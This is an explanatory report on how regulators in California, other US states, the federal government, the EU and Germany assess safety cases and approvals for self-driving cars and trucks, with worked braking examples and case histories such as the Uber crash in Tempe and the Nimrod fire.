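*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the time before the brakes take hold, and *a* is how hard they slow the car. If *t* is half a second and *a* is 7 meters per second squared, a car traveling at 25 mph needs 14.5 meters. It would hit the pedestrian at about 21 mph. At 15 mph it needs only 6.6 meters and stops in time. The company therefore makes its cars slow down beside parked vans, and writes a small safety case with these invented figures:

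| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The car poses no unreasonable risk to someone who steps out from behind a parked van | The three claims below |
| Speed claim | The car slows to 15 mph whenever a van blocks its view | Logs of 2,000 drives past parked vans |
| Reaction claim | The brakes take hold within half a second | 60 track tests with a dummy |
| Braking claim | The car slows at 7 meters per second squared | Brake tests on 20 cars |
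| Assumptions | The road is dry, and the pedestrian appears at least 8 meters ahead | None |

The main claim could be false even if all the evidence were accurate. On a wet road where the car can slow at only 4 meters per second squared, it needs 9.0 meters to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 6 mph. If the company also runs its taxis in the rain, its assumptions leave out part of the danger.

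The evidence for the reaction claim is also weak. By the rule of three, 60 tests without a late reaction show only that the car reacts late less than 5% of the time. A fleet that met this hazard 1,000 times a year could react late up to 50 times. The tests would show even less about children if the company used only an adult-sized dummy.

Missing claims are harder to spot, because a reviewer sees only the hazards the company thought of. Nothing in the table covers a child who runs out 4 meters ahead, or a person whose wheelchair the software mistakes for a shopping cart. A safety case can also go out of date. If a software update raises the reaction time to 0.8 seconds, the car needs 8.6 meters to stop, and the main claim is false even on a dry road.

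### From oil platforms to test cars

British nuclear operators were among the first to write safety cases. The method spread after a 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. A public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator write a safety case and submit it to a regulator for acceptance. The regulator's acceptance was essential because an operator could not simply declare its own argument convincing.

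A safety case can fail even when an outside company is meant to check it. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet over the previous few years, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. When BAE handed over its work, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

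Interest in safety cases grew in the driverless car industry after an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks.

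Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber's software waited one second before braking hard, a delay meant to prevent false alarms. The company relied on the test driver to intervene, but she was looking at her phone.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber's test program had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, and the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The board also faulted Arizona for insufficient oversight.

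A written safety case might not have saved Herzberg, since the people writing it could have overlooked pedestrians outside crosswalks, as the software's designers did. But Uber would have had to state its assumption that one person, alone in the car at night, would always be watching the road, and a competent reviewer would have asked for evidence of that.

### A standard for the argument

In April 2020 UL, an American standards organization, published UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Philip Koopman, who had criticized the use of disengagement rates, led the drafting. UL 4600 gives companies long lists of hazards and other matters to consider, and a company has to justify leaving out any that apply to its product. The lists partly remedy the problem of missing claims, because they include problems that a company's own engineers might not think of. The standard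 sets no maximum crash rate or minimum mileage.

UL 4600 also asks companies to choose measurements that would reveal a false claim once the cars are in service. In the van example, the company could count how often its taxis pass a parked van at more than 15 mph. The standard calls for an assessor who is independent of the design team, but following the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

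In the experience of Loba and colleagues, car companies still commonly write the safety case last. They cite researchers who think ISO 26262, an older standard for faults in car electronics, can give the impression that a safety case is "something to complete just before deployment". The same researchers read UL 4600 as making the safety case the foundation of the design. Timing matters because an engineer who discovers early that nothing supports the reaction claim can change the sensors, but a week before launch it is easier to look for a test that seems to support the claim.

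### What Waymo and Aurora have published

Waymo's main claim is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023), its researchers explain the approach and divide hazards into those from the design of the hardware and software, those from how the car behaves in traffic, and those from running the service, such as poor maintenance.

A second paper by Waymo's researchers, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), lists criteria for approving new software. The criteria include predicted collision risk, performance in emergencies, compliance with traffic rules and cybersecurity. The paper doesn't give the passing scores, so outsiders can't tell how strict the criteria are or how close a release came to failing. Waymo's own staff decide whether to approve each release.

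In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its safety case program and its remote assistance program. Such an audit can show that the company has a sensible procedure and follows it, but it doesn't provide an independent estimate of how often the cars will crash. Waymo has kept the full safety case private, including most of the evidence the auditors would have needed to judge the driving.

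Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. The main claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles drive proficiently, fail safely, improve continuously, withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and come from a trustworthy company. Uber's self-driving division had published an outline with the same five parts in 2019, after the Tempe crash, and Aurora bought the division soon afterward.

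The outline shows which questions Aurora intended to answer, but most of the answers are private. Aurora has had a board of outside safety advisers since 2021, but the board doesn't approve its launches. In spring 2025 Aurora declared the safety case for its Dallas–Houston route complete and began hauling freight with nobody in the cab. Within weeks PACCAR, which had built the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but maintained that the trucks could operate safely without an observer.

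Another truck developer, Kodiak, told investors that 93% of the claims and evidence in its safety case for driverless highway trucks were "materially complete" at the end of August, up from 84% in February (Kodiak AI, 2026). It planned to finish the case and start driverless highway service by the end of the year. Kodiak writes a separate safety case for each operating environment, and had already completed one for the Permian Basin, an oil region where it had 35 driverless trucks working by mid-2026.

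Kodiak's score measures how much of the safety case is finished, not how safe the trucks are. If the safety case had 300 items of equal weight, 21 would still be incomplete, and any of them might concern a fatal hazard. Kodiak AI said the remaining work was mostly final verification and validation, which includes the tests most likely to reveal that something doesn't work. A company that has promised investors a launch date has a reason to interpret ambiguous results favorably.

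### What California asks for

Under the legal definition in California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a safety case must give a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" argument that safety engineering has removed any unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury or "exacerbating injury". "Exacerbating injury" would cover a car that worsens a crash victim's injuries by moving after the collision. Much of the definition matches one that the British Ministry of Defence has used for military equipment.

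The company must describe its evidence in five areas of safety. The table applies each one to the parked van.

| Safety area | What it covers | A problem in the van example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | Faults in the hardware or software | A sensor fails as the car passes the van |
| Safety of the intended function | Dangers that remain when everything works as designed | No sensor can see behind the van |
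| Artificial intelligence safety | Risks particular to machine learning | The software has rarely seen children in costumes and fails to recognize one |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks on the car or the systems that support it | An intruder disables the rule that slows the car |
| Operational safety | How the company runs the service | Staff send out a car with a dirty camera |

The description must also cover 14 "core safety information elements". Six concern the vehicle: its intended use, its operational design domain (ODD), the design of the system, how the company fitted the system to the vehicle, how the company tested the result, and how the system communicates with people. Three concern the organization: its safety management, fleet maintenance and remote operations. Three more cover how the company responds to incidents, what it does after a crash and how its vehicles deal with emergency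 crews. The last two are cybersecurity and preventing misuse.

A company that tests with a driver in the seat can omit four of these elements: the ODD, remote operations, emergency crews and misuse. If any other element doesn't apply, the company must explain why.

The rule is more exact about organization than about driving. A company with remote assistants must report the average and maximum delay in the connection between them and its vehicles. Its account of safety management must include examples of safety incidents it detected and how it dealt with them. But a company "may", rather than must, explain how its tests cover dangerous situations nobody has yet identified. None of the 14 elements requires a predicted crash rate, so a company could describe its methods thoroughly without committing to a result.

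### A description instead of the evidence

The California DMV asks for a "comprehensive description" of the safety case. Its first draft of this requirement, in 2025, called for a completed safety case with the evidence. The DMV changed this after public comments, reasoning that the full evidence "may be highly technical and voluminous". It dropped the word "completed" because companies revise a safety case throughout the life of the system.

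A description is more practical for a small team of reviewers, but it makes some errors harder to find. In the van example, a company could truthfully write that it had tested the car's reactions on a track with a dummy. The reviewer would not learn that the company ran only 60 tests, all on a dry surface, unless the company said so or the DMV used its power to ask for more.

The DMV also declined to require a single standard, such as UL 4600. It said that automated driving has several recognized approaches to safety but no overarching standard, so each company must name the standards and methods it used. This flexibility avoids locking companies into a method that may turn out to be poor, but it also lets two companies describe their safety in ways that are hard to compare. The DMV took the core elements from best practices of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, so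 the industry helped choose the questions companies must answer.

The DMV also dropped a proposed duty to update the safety case for cars already on the road. The draft would have required a company to send the DMV an updated safety case within 10 business days of a material change. Commenters objected that "material" was unclear and that constant updates would be a burden. The DMV now receives a new description when a company applies for a permit, renews a testing permit or seeks to expand, or when the DMV asks for one. Testing permits last two years, and a company could release many versions of its software in that time. Loba and colleagues argue that a company should monitor and update its safety case continuously after deployment. California encourages this in its rule but doesn't verify it.

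### Has the DMV decided any permits this way?

The DMV has issued at least two permits for which the new rules require a safety case description. In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak became the first companies allowed to test heavy automated trucks in California, as Popa reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026). Kodiak's permit dates from August 13, according to AutoTechInsight's *Kodiak AI receives California DMV permit to test heavy-duty autonomous vehicles*. Within days, Kodiak had a handful of trucks on the road, mostly around its Mountain View office.

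The DMV has not published reasons for either decision, so outsiders can't tell whether a strong safety case persuaded it or a complete file was enough. Under the rules, DMV staff have 10 business days to tell the applicant whether all the documents have arrived. They then conduct a "substantive review" and must give the company a reasonable time to correct any deficiency before refusing the permit. In this report's terms, the safety case is now required evidence in California, but no published decision shows that it is relied-on evidence.

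These permits were also an easy test of the new requirement. A safety driver must stay behind the wheel, so the applicants could leave out the four elements that apply only to driverless vehicles. The driver is the main protection if the safety case is wrong. A company that wants to test a truck with an empty cab will have to submit a fuller description.

California adopted the rules on April 28, 2026, and Nuro received its driverless testing permit in May. Some provisions took effect immediately and others later, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, so the DMV may have reviewed Nuro's application under the old rules. The DMV had approved Waymo's expansion into new parts of the state in November 2025, before any company had to describe a safety case.

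A court could still undo the truck permits. Teamsters California, a union that represents truck drivers, sued the DMV on August 5 and asked a judge to repeal the regulations. It argues that the department failed to study the economic effects of driverless trucks as the law requires and did not properly weigh the risk to other road users, Popa reports.

### Can a company judge its own car?

People who write a safety case have to prove that the system is safe, which can lead them to favor supporting evidence. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this criticism in 2011 and argued that engineers should look for ways the system could be unsafe. Loba and colleagues cite a related concern, that engineers who gather evidence before they write the argument will build the argument around whatever evidence they have. For example, the Nimrod's 30 years of flying were easy to find as evidence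 but gave its reviewers too little information.

Supporters answer that the problem is writing the case too late. Loba and colleagues want companies to start the argument with the first design and develop the two together, so that the claims determine which tests the engineers run. This should reduce the temptation to choose claims that fit existing tests, but the same people would still decide which hazards to include. Giving another team the job of disproving the case would help, because an engineer trying to make the taxi hit the pedestrian would probably test it on a wet road early on.

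Companies also write safety cases to defend themselves in court. Loba and colleagues, some of whom work for vehicle companies, say avoiding liability is a key reason to have one. That gives a company a reason to be careful, since a lawyer could use a false claim against it after a crash. It may also encourage vague claims, such as "the car slows appropriately near parked vehicles," which are almost impossible to disprove. A regulator can counter this by asking for a number, such as "the car slows to 15 mph," which is easy to check against the car's logs.

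Even an honest and careful company may not know when its evidence is sufficient. Song and colleagues interviewed nine testing experts, one of whom used Goal Structuring Notation but found it hard to define "safe enough" at the top of the diagram. Two others said established methods of safety argument were hard to apply to systems that learn from data. None reported a generally effective solution to either problem, though nine people are too few to represent the industry.

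California's DMV answers doubts about its own expertise by saying it can consult outside specialists. State law encourages this, and the DMV says that judging compliance takes the same specialized knowledge as writing the rules. The experts must sign confidentiality agreements, which should make companies more willing to show them trade secrets. But under the rules, the review only "may involve" such experts, so the DMV could approve a safety case without consulting any, and the public might never learn whether it had consulted them.

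Outside experts could be useful without reading everything if they spot-checked claims at random, as Euro NCAP does with simulations. If the evidence for 15 of 300 claims were inadequate, checking the original test records for 30 random claims would expose at least one of those 15 about 80% of the time. The DMV could also compare the claims with the crash, system failure and hard braking reports it now collects. If a company claimed that its cars rarely brake hard for pedestrians, a few months of its own reports could prove it wrong.

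The SELF-DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would make the quality of these checks more important. It would bar states from restricting the introduction of an automated driving system whose manufacturer has developed a safety case, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*. Unless the final law also made someone responsible for judging the safety case, a company could gain that protection without having convinced any regulator.

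## What was asked by the federal government and by states without a safety review?

In Texas, Arizona and Florida, a company can carry paying passengers in driverless cars without showing any official how well the cars drive. The federal government doesn't ask for this evidence either, unless the vehicle lacks equipment that federal standards require, such as a brake pedal. California, by contrast, makes a company describe its safety case before it can begin testing.

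### Why an ordinary car needs no federal approval

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA investigates when a certified vehicle appears not to meet them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

Federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but not how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives. NHTSA explained in *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) that a manufacturer may add any feature if the vehicle meets the standards and has no defect that poses an unreasonable risk. A company that adds sensors and software to a car with a steering wheel and pedals therefore needs no federal permission to let the car drive itself. NHTSA has invited developers to publish safety self-assessments but has no way to compel them to.

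NHTSA's main power is to order a recall if it finds a safety defect, including one in the software, once the cars are on the road. Companies often recall their cars before NHTSA orders them to, as Zoox did in July 2026 when it recalled all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke (Carrier Management (2026)). In a recall dispute, NHTSA has to show that the cars aren't safe enough, whereas California requires the company to show that they are before they carry passengers.

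Tesla's first robotaxi service shows how little NHTSA can do before a service opens. Tesla had to answer the agency's questions, but it didn't have to wait until NHTSA was satisfied. Six weeks before the service opened in Austin in June 2025, Tesla received NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), which sought details of the driving system it was developing. NHTSA wrote again on July 1 to ask about the size of the fleet, among other things. According to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025), Tesla answered in meetings and requested confidentiality, so no public version of its answers exists.

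### Nuro and the missing mirrors

A company whose vehicle can't meet a standard may apply for an exemption. NHTSA can grant the request only if it decides that doing so would benefit the public and fit the aims of the vehicle safety law. It must also find one of four things: the standard would cause the company economic hardship, the exemption would help the company develop a new safety feature, the exemption would help it develop a low-emission vehicle, or the standard prevents it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies.

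In October 2018, Nuro applied for a federal exemption for the R2X, an electric delivery vehicle with no seats and a top speed of 25 mph. Federal rules for such slow vehicles don't require a steering wheel or pedals, so Nuro needed relief only from the requirements for mirrors, a windshield and the backup camera's display. It argued that mirrors are useless to software that relies on cameras, and that they could strike a pedestrian. It also argued that a standard windshield would have no occupants to protect, and that its rigid frame would interfere with the soft front end Nuro had designed to reduce harm to people the vehicle hit.

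NHTSA compared the R2X with an otherwise identical vehicle that had the parts the R2X lacked. Both would use the same automated driving system, so any weakness in its driving would affect both equally and could not count against the exemption. The agency found the R2X at least as safe as the compliant version and granted the exemption in February 2020. It relied on Nuro's petition, public comments and its own engineering judgment. In a footnote, the agency added that it had no reason, based on Nuro's road-testing record, to think the driving system posed an unreasonable risk.

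Nuro already had a compliant vehicle, the R1, which had mirrors and a windshield. In December 2018 it began delivering groceries in Scottsdale, Arizona, with nobody aboard. Nuro needed no federal permission for the R1 to drive itself, but it waited almost 16 months for permission to leave a few parts off a nearly identical vehicle.

Several safety groups objected that the petition contained too little about the vehicle's driving. The Center for Auto Safety, which made the most careful case, argued that the standards assume a human driver, so a company that wants to remove the mirrors should prove that its software reacts to danger as a person using mirrors would. NHTSA answered that the group had cited no legal basis for this requirement. The agency's reading of the law is reasonable, but its method leaves driving ability out of the comparison. NHTSA left open whether driving ability could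 matter for a vehicle that needed many more exemptions.

### Zoox's two exemptions

Zoox first tried to avoid needing an exemption by certifying in 2022 that its robotaxi, which has no manual controls, met the existing standards. NHTSA opened an investigation, and the dispute lasted about two years until Zoox agreed to apply for an exemption (Axios, *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*, 2026). In its June 2025 request, Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith but acknowledged NHTSA's position that the law required certain hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors.

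On August 4, 2025, NHTSA (2025) let Zoox carry the public in a demonstration program, using a separate power to exempt vehicles for demonstrations. It set 28 conditions. Zoox could not keep fares, leave the approved areas or drive in heavy rain, thick fog or winds above 25 mph. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty whenever the vehicles were running.

Zoox had to report a crash within one business day. It had five business days to report that a vehicle had stood in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not proceed without outside help. Every month it sent NHTSA each vehicle's mileage and reports of hard braking, lost connections and unplanned disengagements. NHTSA later refused to require mileage from every company under the Standing General Order, and California stopped asking for disengagements eight months after NHTSA asked Zoox for them. The usual objection to disengagement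 counts is weaker here because NHTSA was following one fleet, not ranking companies.

Zoox could run no more than 50 vehicles at once until it had filed a report on a full month of operation, supplied certain performance metrics and met with NHTSA. The public copy of the letter blacks out those metrics, so outsiders can't tell what NHTSA wanted to measure or whether it had a passing score in mind.

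To charge fares, Zoox needed the kind of exemption that Nuro had received. On August 22, 2025, it applied to be exempted from parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, mirrors, windshield wipers and airbags. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), Zoox described how its ADS worked and how it would run the service, and attached nine appendices. NHTSA then asked for more information about the vehicle, the ADS and operations. Zoox requested confidentiality for parts of this material, so the public versions have gaps.

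NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption because it found the vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. But the agency wrote that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when it decides on an exemption, and that no performance requirements exist for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), this means NHTSA must judge the vehicle and not the overall safety of its driving technology. For example, the agency can ask whether the vehicle stops in as short a distance as a car with a brake pedal, but it can't refuse the exemption on the ground that the software might brake too late for a cyclist.

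NHTSA instead used conditions to regulate the driving. It will issue "Operational Authorizations" that can expand as the technology matures. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates and keep its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety issues.

| Exemption | What the vehicle could do | What NHTSA had to decide | Limit on vehicles |
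|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro, February 2020 | Deliver goods commercially, with nobody aboard | Whether it was as safe as a version with mirrors and a windshield | 2,500 in any 12 months |
| Zoox, August 2025 | Carry passengers without keeping fares | Whether to allow a demonstration, and on what conditions | A list of named vehicles, at first 50 at a time |
| Zoox, July 2026 | Carry passengers commercially | Whether it was as safe overall as a compliant vehicle | 2,500 a year for two years |

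Cathy Chase, the president of a highway safety group, objected that the government was favoring mass deployment of automated vehicles when "there's no evidence yet that they're safe". Her objection is too sweeping for Waymo, whose record on injuries is strong, but it is a fair criticism of the Zoox decision, since outsiders couldn't calculate Zoox's crash rate.

### Tesla's attempt to avoid an exemption

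Tesla has now taken the route that Zoox abandoned. On September 3, 2026, it began offering rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, and told NHTSA that it had certified the car as compliant with federal safety standards. The agency opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), investigators want to know how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards don't apply to the car.

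The brake standard is the most obvious difficulty, because it requires that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control" and the Cybercab doesn't have one. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, which the company had to answer under oath. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got until October 30 and then marked its entire response confidential (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*).

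NHTSA is rewriting several of the standards, including those for brake pedals and mirrors, but says the existing ones remain in force until it finishes. If Tesla's reading prevails, the company will have avoided the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year and all the conditions that Zoox accepted. Texas had 45 registered Cybercabs when rides began and 1,224 on December 4, though some may not have been carrying passengers.

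The audit concerns whether the Cybercab has the required equipment, so a decision against Tesla would not mean the car drives badly. Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise and Aurora, told Axios that the Zoox ruling helps Tesla because it confirms that driving performance is not central to meeting the standards.

### What Texas and Arizona ask a company to declare

Texas allowed driverless cars from 2017 without a special permit. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* changed this for commercial services. It took effect on September 1, 2025, but state agencies first had to write rules. Companies have needed an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) only since May 28, 2026, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. By then Tesla was already running cars without a supervisor in Austin, Dallas and Houston.

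The requirements below come from TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) and FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026). The last column is an assessment of what an official could learn from the paperwork.

| Requirement in Texas | Can an official check it from documents? |
|---|---|
| A plan for dealing with police, firefighters and other first responders, filed with the Department of Public Safety | Yes, though a good plan doesn't prove that the cars will follow it |
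| Liability insurance | Yes |
| Valid vehicle registration | Yes |
| A device that records data for use after a crash | Partly, from the vehicle's specifications |
| An ADS that complies with federal law | Only to a small extent, since no federal standard covers its driving |
| Ability to obey traffic laws | No, it would take test results or observation |
| Ability to reach a safe stop if the system fails | No, for the same reason |

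Texas accepts the company's word that its vehicles have the two abilities that matter most on the road. It doesn't require a minimum number of test miles, a crash rate or a safety case. Officials can reject an incomplete application, but these requirements give them no way to tell a good driving system from a poor one.

The state can later suspend a company's authorization if its cars endanger the public. When enforcement began, TxDMV also opened an online process for complaints about serious safety concerns, as it announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). People can report a car that drives into a fire scene, but their complaints won't show whether the fleet has twice as many injury crashes as human drivers.

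Arizona has a similar system and doesn't require a safety case either. Under a law it passed in 2021, a company that wants to run cars with no human driver must give the state a plan for dealing with police and a written statement that the cars comply with federal law, can obey traffic laws, can stop safely after a failure, and are registered and insured.

Waymo opened its first driverless service in Phoenix and went on to have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a record that supporters of light rules can cite. Uber's fatal crash in 2018 also happened in Arizona. Waymo's success shows that a careful company can do well without a state review, but not that the state could have identified a careless company.

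### Tesla in Texas and in California

As of November 2026, the cars in Tesla's service had no human supervisor in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio, Texas, or in Miami, Orlando and Tampa, Florida. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car still had a person at the wheel. Florida has not required a state safety permit for driverless cars since 2019.

Tesla (2026) explained in a February filing with the CPUC that its limousine-type permit is enough for the Bay Area service because the cars there use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a level 2 system. As of August 2026, Tesla had no CPUC permit to charge for driverless rides. Waymo had asked the CPUC to stop companies with level 2 systems from calling their services "driverless" or "robotaxi". Tesla replied that existing laws against misleading advertising were enough.

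According to the same filing, some of the remote operators who support Tesla's Austin service work in the Bay Area. They can therefore help cars in Texas that have nobody at the wheel, while Tesla's passengers in the Bay Area ride with a driver.

California's mileage minimum is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Tesla's cars had driven more than 3.3 million miles without a supervisor by October 2026. But Tesla would also have to pass the DMV's safety review before it could remove the driver in California. Tesla's use of a supervisor there shows that the rules affect where a company will run without a driver. It doesn't prove that Tesla would fail the review, since a company may have commercial reasons to expand elsewhere first.

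There is little public evidence on Tesla's safety. Tesla told the CPUC that a driver using its supervised system is seven times less likely to have a crash. That figure measures a person and software working together, so it can't show how safely the software drives alone.

In January 2026, Electrek used federal crash reports and Tesla's disclosed mileage to estimate that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about once every 55,000 miles. US drivers have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, but comparing the two figures overstates the gap because the federal reports include many minor bumps. If 22% of the robotaxi crashes were police-reportable, the share IIHS found in its review, Tesla's rate would be about one such crash every 250,000 miles. That is twice the national rate but about the same as the rate for human drivers in four of Waymo's cities.

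Even that result may make Tesla's cars look safer than they are. The cars drove nearly all of those miles with a safety monitor aboard who could prevent some crashes. IIHS also worked from reports filed before the 2025 rule change exempted many small collisions, so more than 22% of Tesla's reported crashes may have been serious enough for a police report. The estimate can't establish whether Tesla's cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

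The mileage since then would support a better comparison. Over 3.3 million miles, human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about 12 injury crashes. If Tesla published its injury crashes and mileage for each city, outsiders could tell whether its rate was much higher or lower than the human rate.

### Federal proposals

In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary program, the ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP). Companies that joined would have had an independent assessor examine their safety case and safety management, and would have regularly given NHTSA data on their operations. This would have been much closer to a federal safety review than anything described so far, although a company with a weak case could have chosen not to join. NHTSA did not list AV STEP among its measures in the July 2026 *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to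 Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

NHTSA is now working toward the first federal performance standards for automated driving. It is funding a three-year, $5 million project with an SAE affiliate to gather data for them, and Morrison expects the standards by the end of the Trump administration. The vehicle safety law requires standards to be objective, so these are more likely to be repeatable tests than a written argument like a safety case. Manufacturers would presumably still certify their own cars, but for the first time they would have to certify something about how the cars drive. NHTSA wants a single national standard to replace the varying state rules, which could limit California's power to require more.

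The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) would shield manufacturers from state restrictions if they have a safety case. It had reached a House subcommittee by February. The bill also aims to set federal safety standards and strengthen NHTSA's authority, according to *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (Cannon, 2026).

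## What do regulators in Europe and Asia require?

Tesla certified the Cybercab itself and began offering rides before any federal official had checked the car. In the European Union, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve a vehicle design before anyone may sell or use it, under a system called type approval. The manufacturer submits documents and test vehicles. The authority, or a laboratory it appoints (a "technical service" in EU law), compares the design with the rules and runs tests. Every vehicle the company then builds must match the approved type. An approval from one EU country is valid in all the others.

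Official tests can still miss a great deal. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect a laboratory emissions test and reduce pollution during it. European authorities had approved these cars. Researchers in the United States exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An authority that always runs the same test can learn little about a car built to pass it, so it matters how much the authority can vary the conditions and investigate beyond the documents it receives.

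### The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles

The EU's 2022 rules cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. The manufacturer must prepare a three-part file.

| Part of the file | Main contents | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Brief account of the system, its operational design domain (ODD) and its testing | The authority |
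| Formal documentation | Detailed design, safety measures and limits of the system | The authority, until at least 10 years after production ends |
| Confidential analysis | Hazard analysis, test plans and test results | The manufacturer, which must open it to inspection |

The European Commission requires "targeted spot checks and tests" to establish that the manufacturer's safety argument is sound and that its engineers did what the documents describe. The authority doesn't have to read every test record. Inspectors can view confidential evidence at the company's offices, so the company doesn't have to withhold it to protect trade secrets.

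The authority must then run or witness physical tests. It chooses the combinations of speed, road curvature and obstacles, and may add situations that the rules don't list. It also checks the car in real traffic and simulates faults in individual parts to see how the car reacts. A manufacturer can use simulation for some of the evidence but can't get approval with simulation alone.

Some of the tests have numerical limits. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated driving system (ADS) must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

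*T* = *v*/2*a* + *r* + *b*/2

where *v* is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, *a* is its hardest braking, *r* is its reaction time and *b* is the time the brakes take to reach full force. The original 2022 text sets these at 6 meters per second squared, 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds for a car with belted passengers. At a closing speed of 60 km/h (37 mph), *T* is 1.64 seconds. A bus with standing passengers can't brake as hard for a vehicle cutting in without throwing them over, so it gets 3.63 seconds. The limit applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

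If a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle and the car can't avoid a collision, it must also slow by at least 20 km/h (12 mph) before impact. The hypothetical taxi that passed a parked van at 25 mph and hit a pedestrian at 21 mph would fail, because it slowed by only 4 mph. California's rules contain no comparable requirement.

The EU is less exact about overall risk. It defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service, and lets the manufacturer choose how to show that its cars meet this standard. A footnote suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death to confirm that it meets the target. Even 1,500 vehicles driving 12 hours a day would take more than four years to do this, so a manufacturer can't confirm it before launch.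 The authority therefore has to rely on the manufacturer's safety argument when assessing the risk of death, much as an American regulator would.

The manufacturer also needs a certificate for its safety management system, the procedures it uses to find and fix hazards. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority must withdraw it if the company doesn't immediately address any major failings the authority finds. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must report serious crashes without delay. It also reports every year on problems such as driving outside the ODD, generally as a rate per hour or per kilometer. These rates account for how much the vehicles drive, information whose absence makes the US federal crash reports hard to use. However, the manufacturer's reports go to officials, and the public may not see them.

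*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) amended these rules in March. In May, EU type approval for level 4 vehicles was still available only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The Commission said in 2022 that it wanted experience with a few vehicles before writing rules for mass production.

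### Germany approves the place as well as the vehicle

EU approval covers the vehicle, but each country decides how driverless vehicles may operate in its traffic. Germany passed a law for level 4 vehicles in 2021, a year before the EU had rules for them. The manufacturer applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) for an operating permit, and a state authority must also approve the area where the vehicle will run. The law doesn't prescribe what these areas should be like, so the transport ministry published a guide in 2024 to help the states assess them consistently.

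The law requires that a person called the technical supervisor be able to switch the vehicle off from outside and authorize maneuvers when it gets stuck. The vehicle must check any maneuver the supervisor gives it, and if the maneuver would endanger someone, it must stay safely stopped instead of carrying it out. It must also stop safely if it loses its radio connection.

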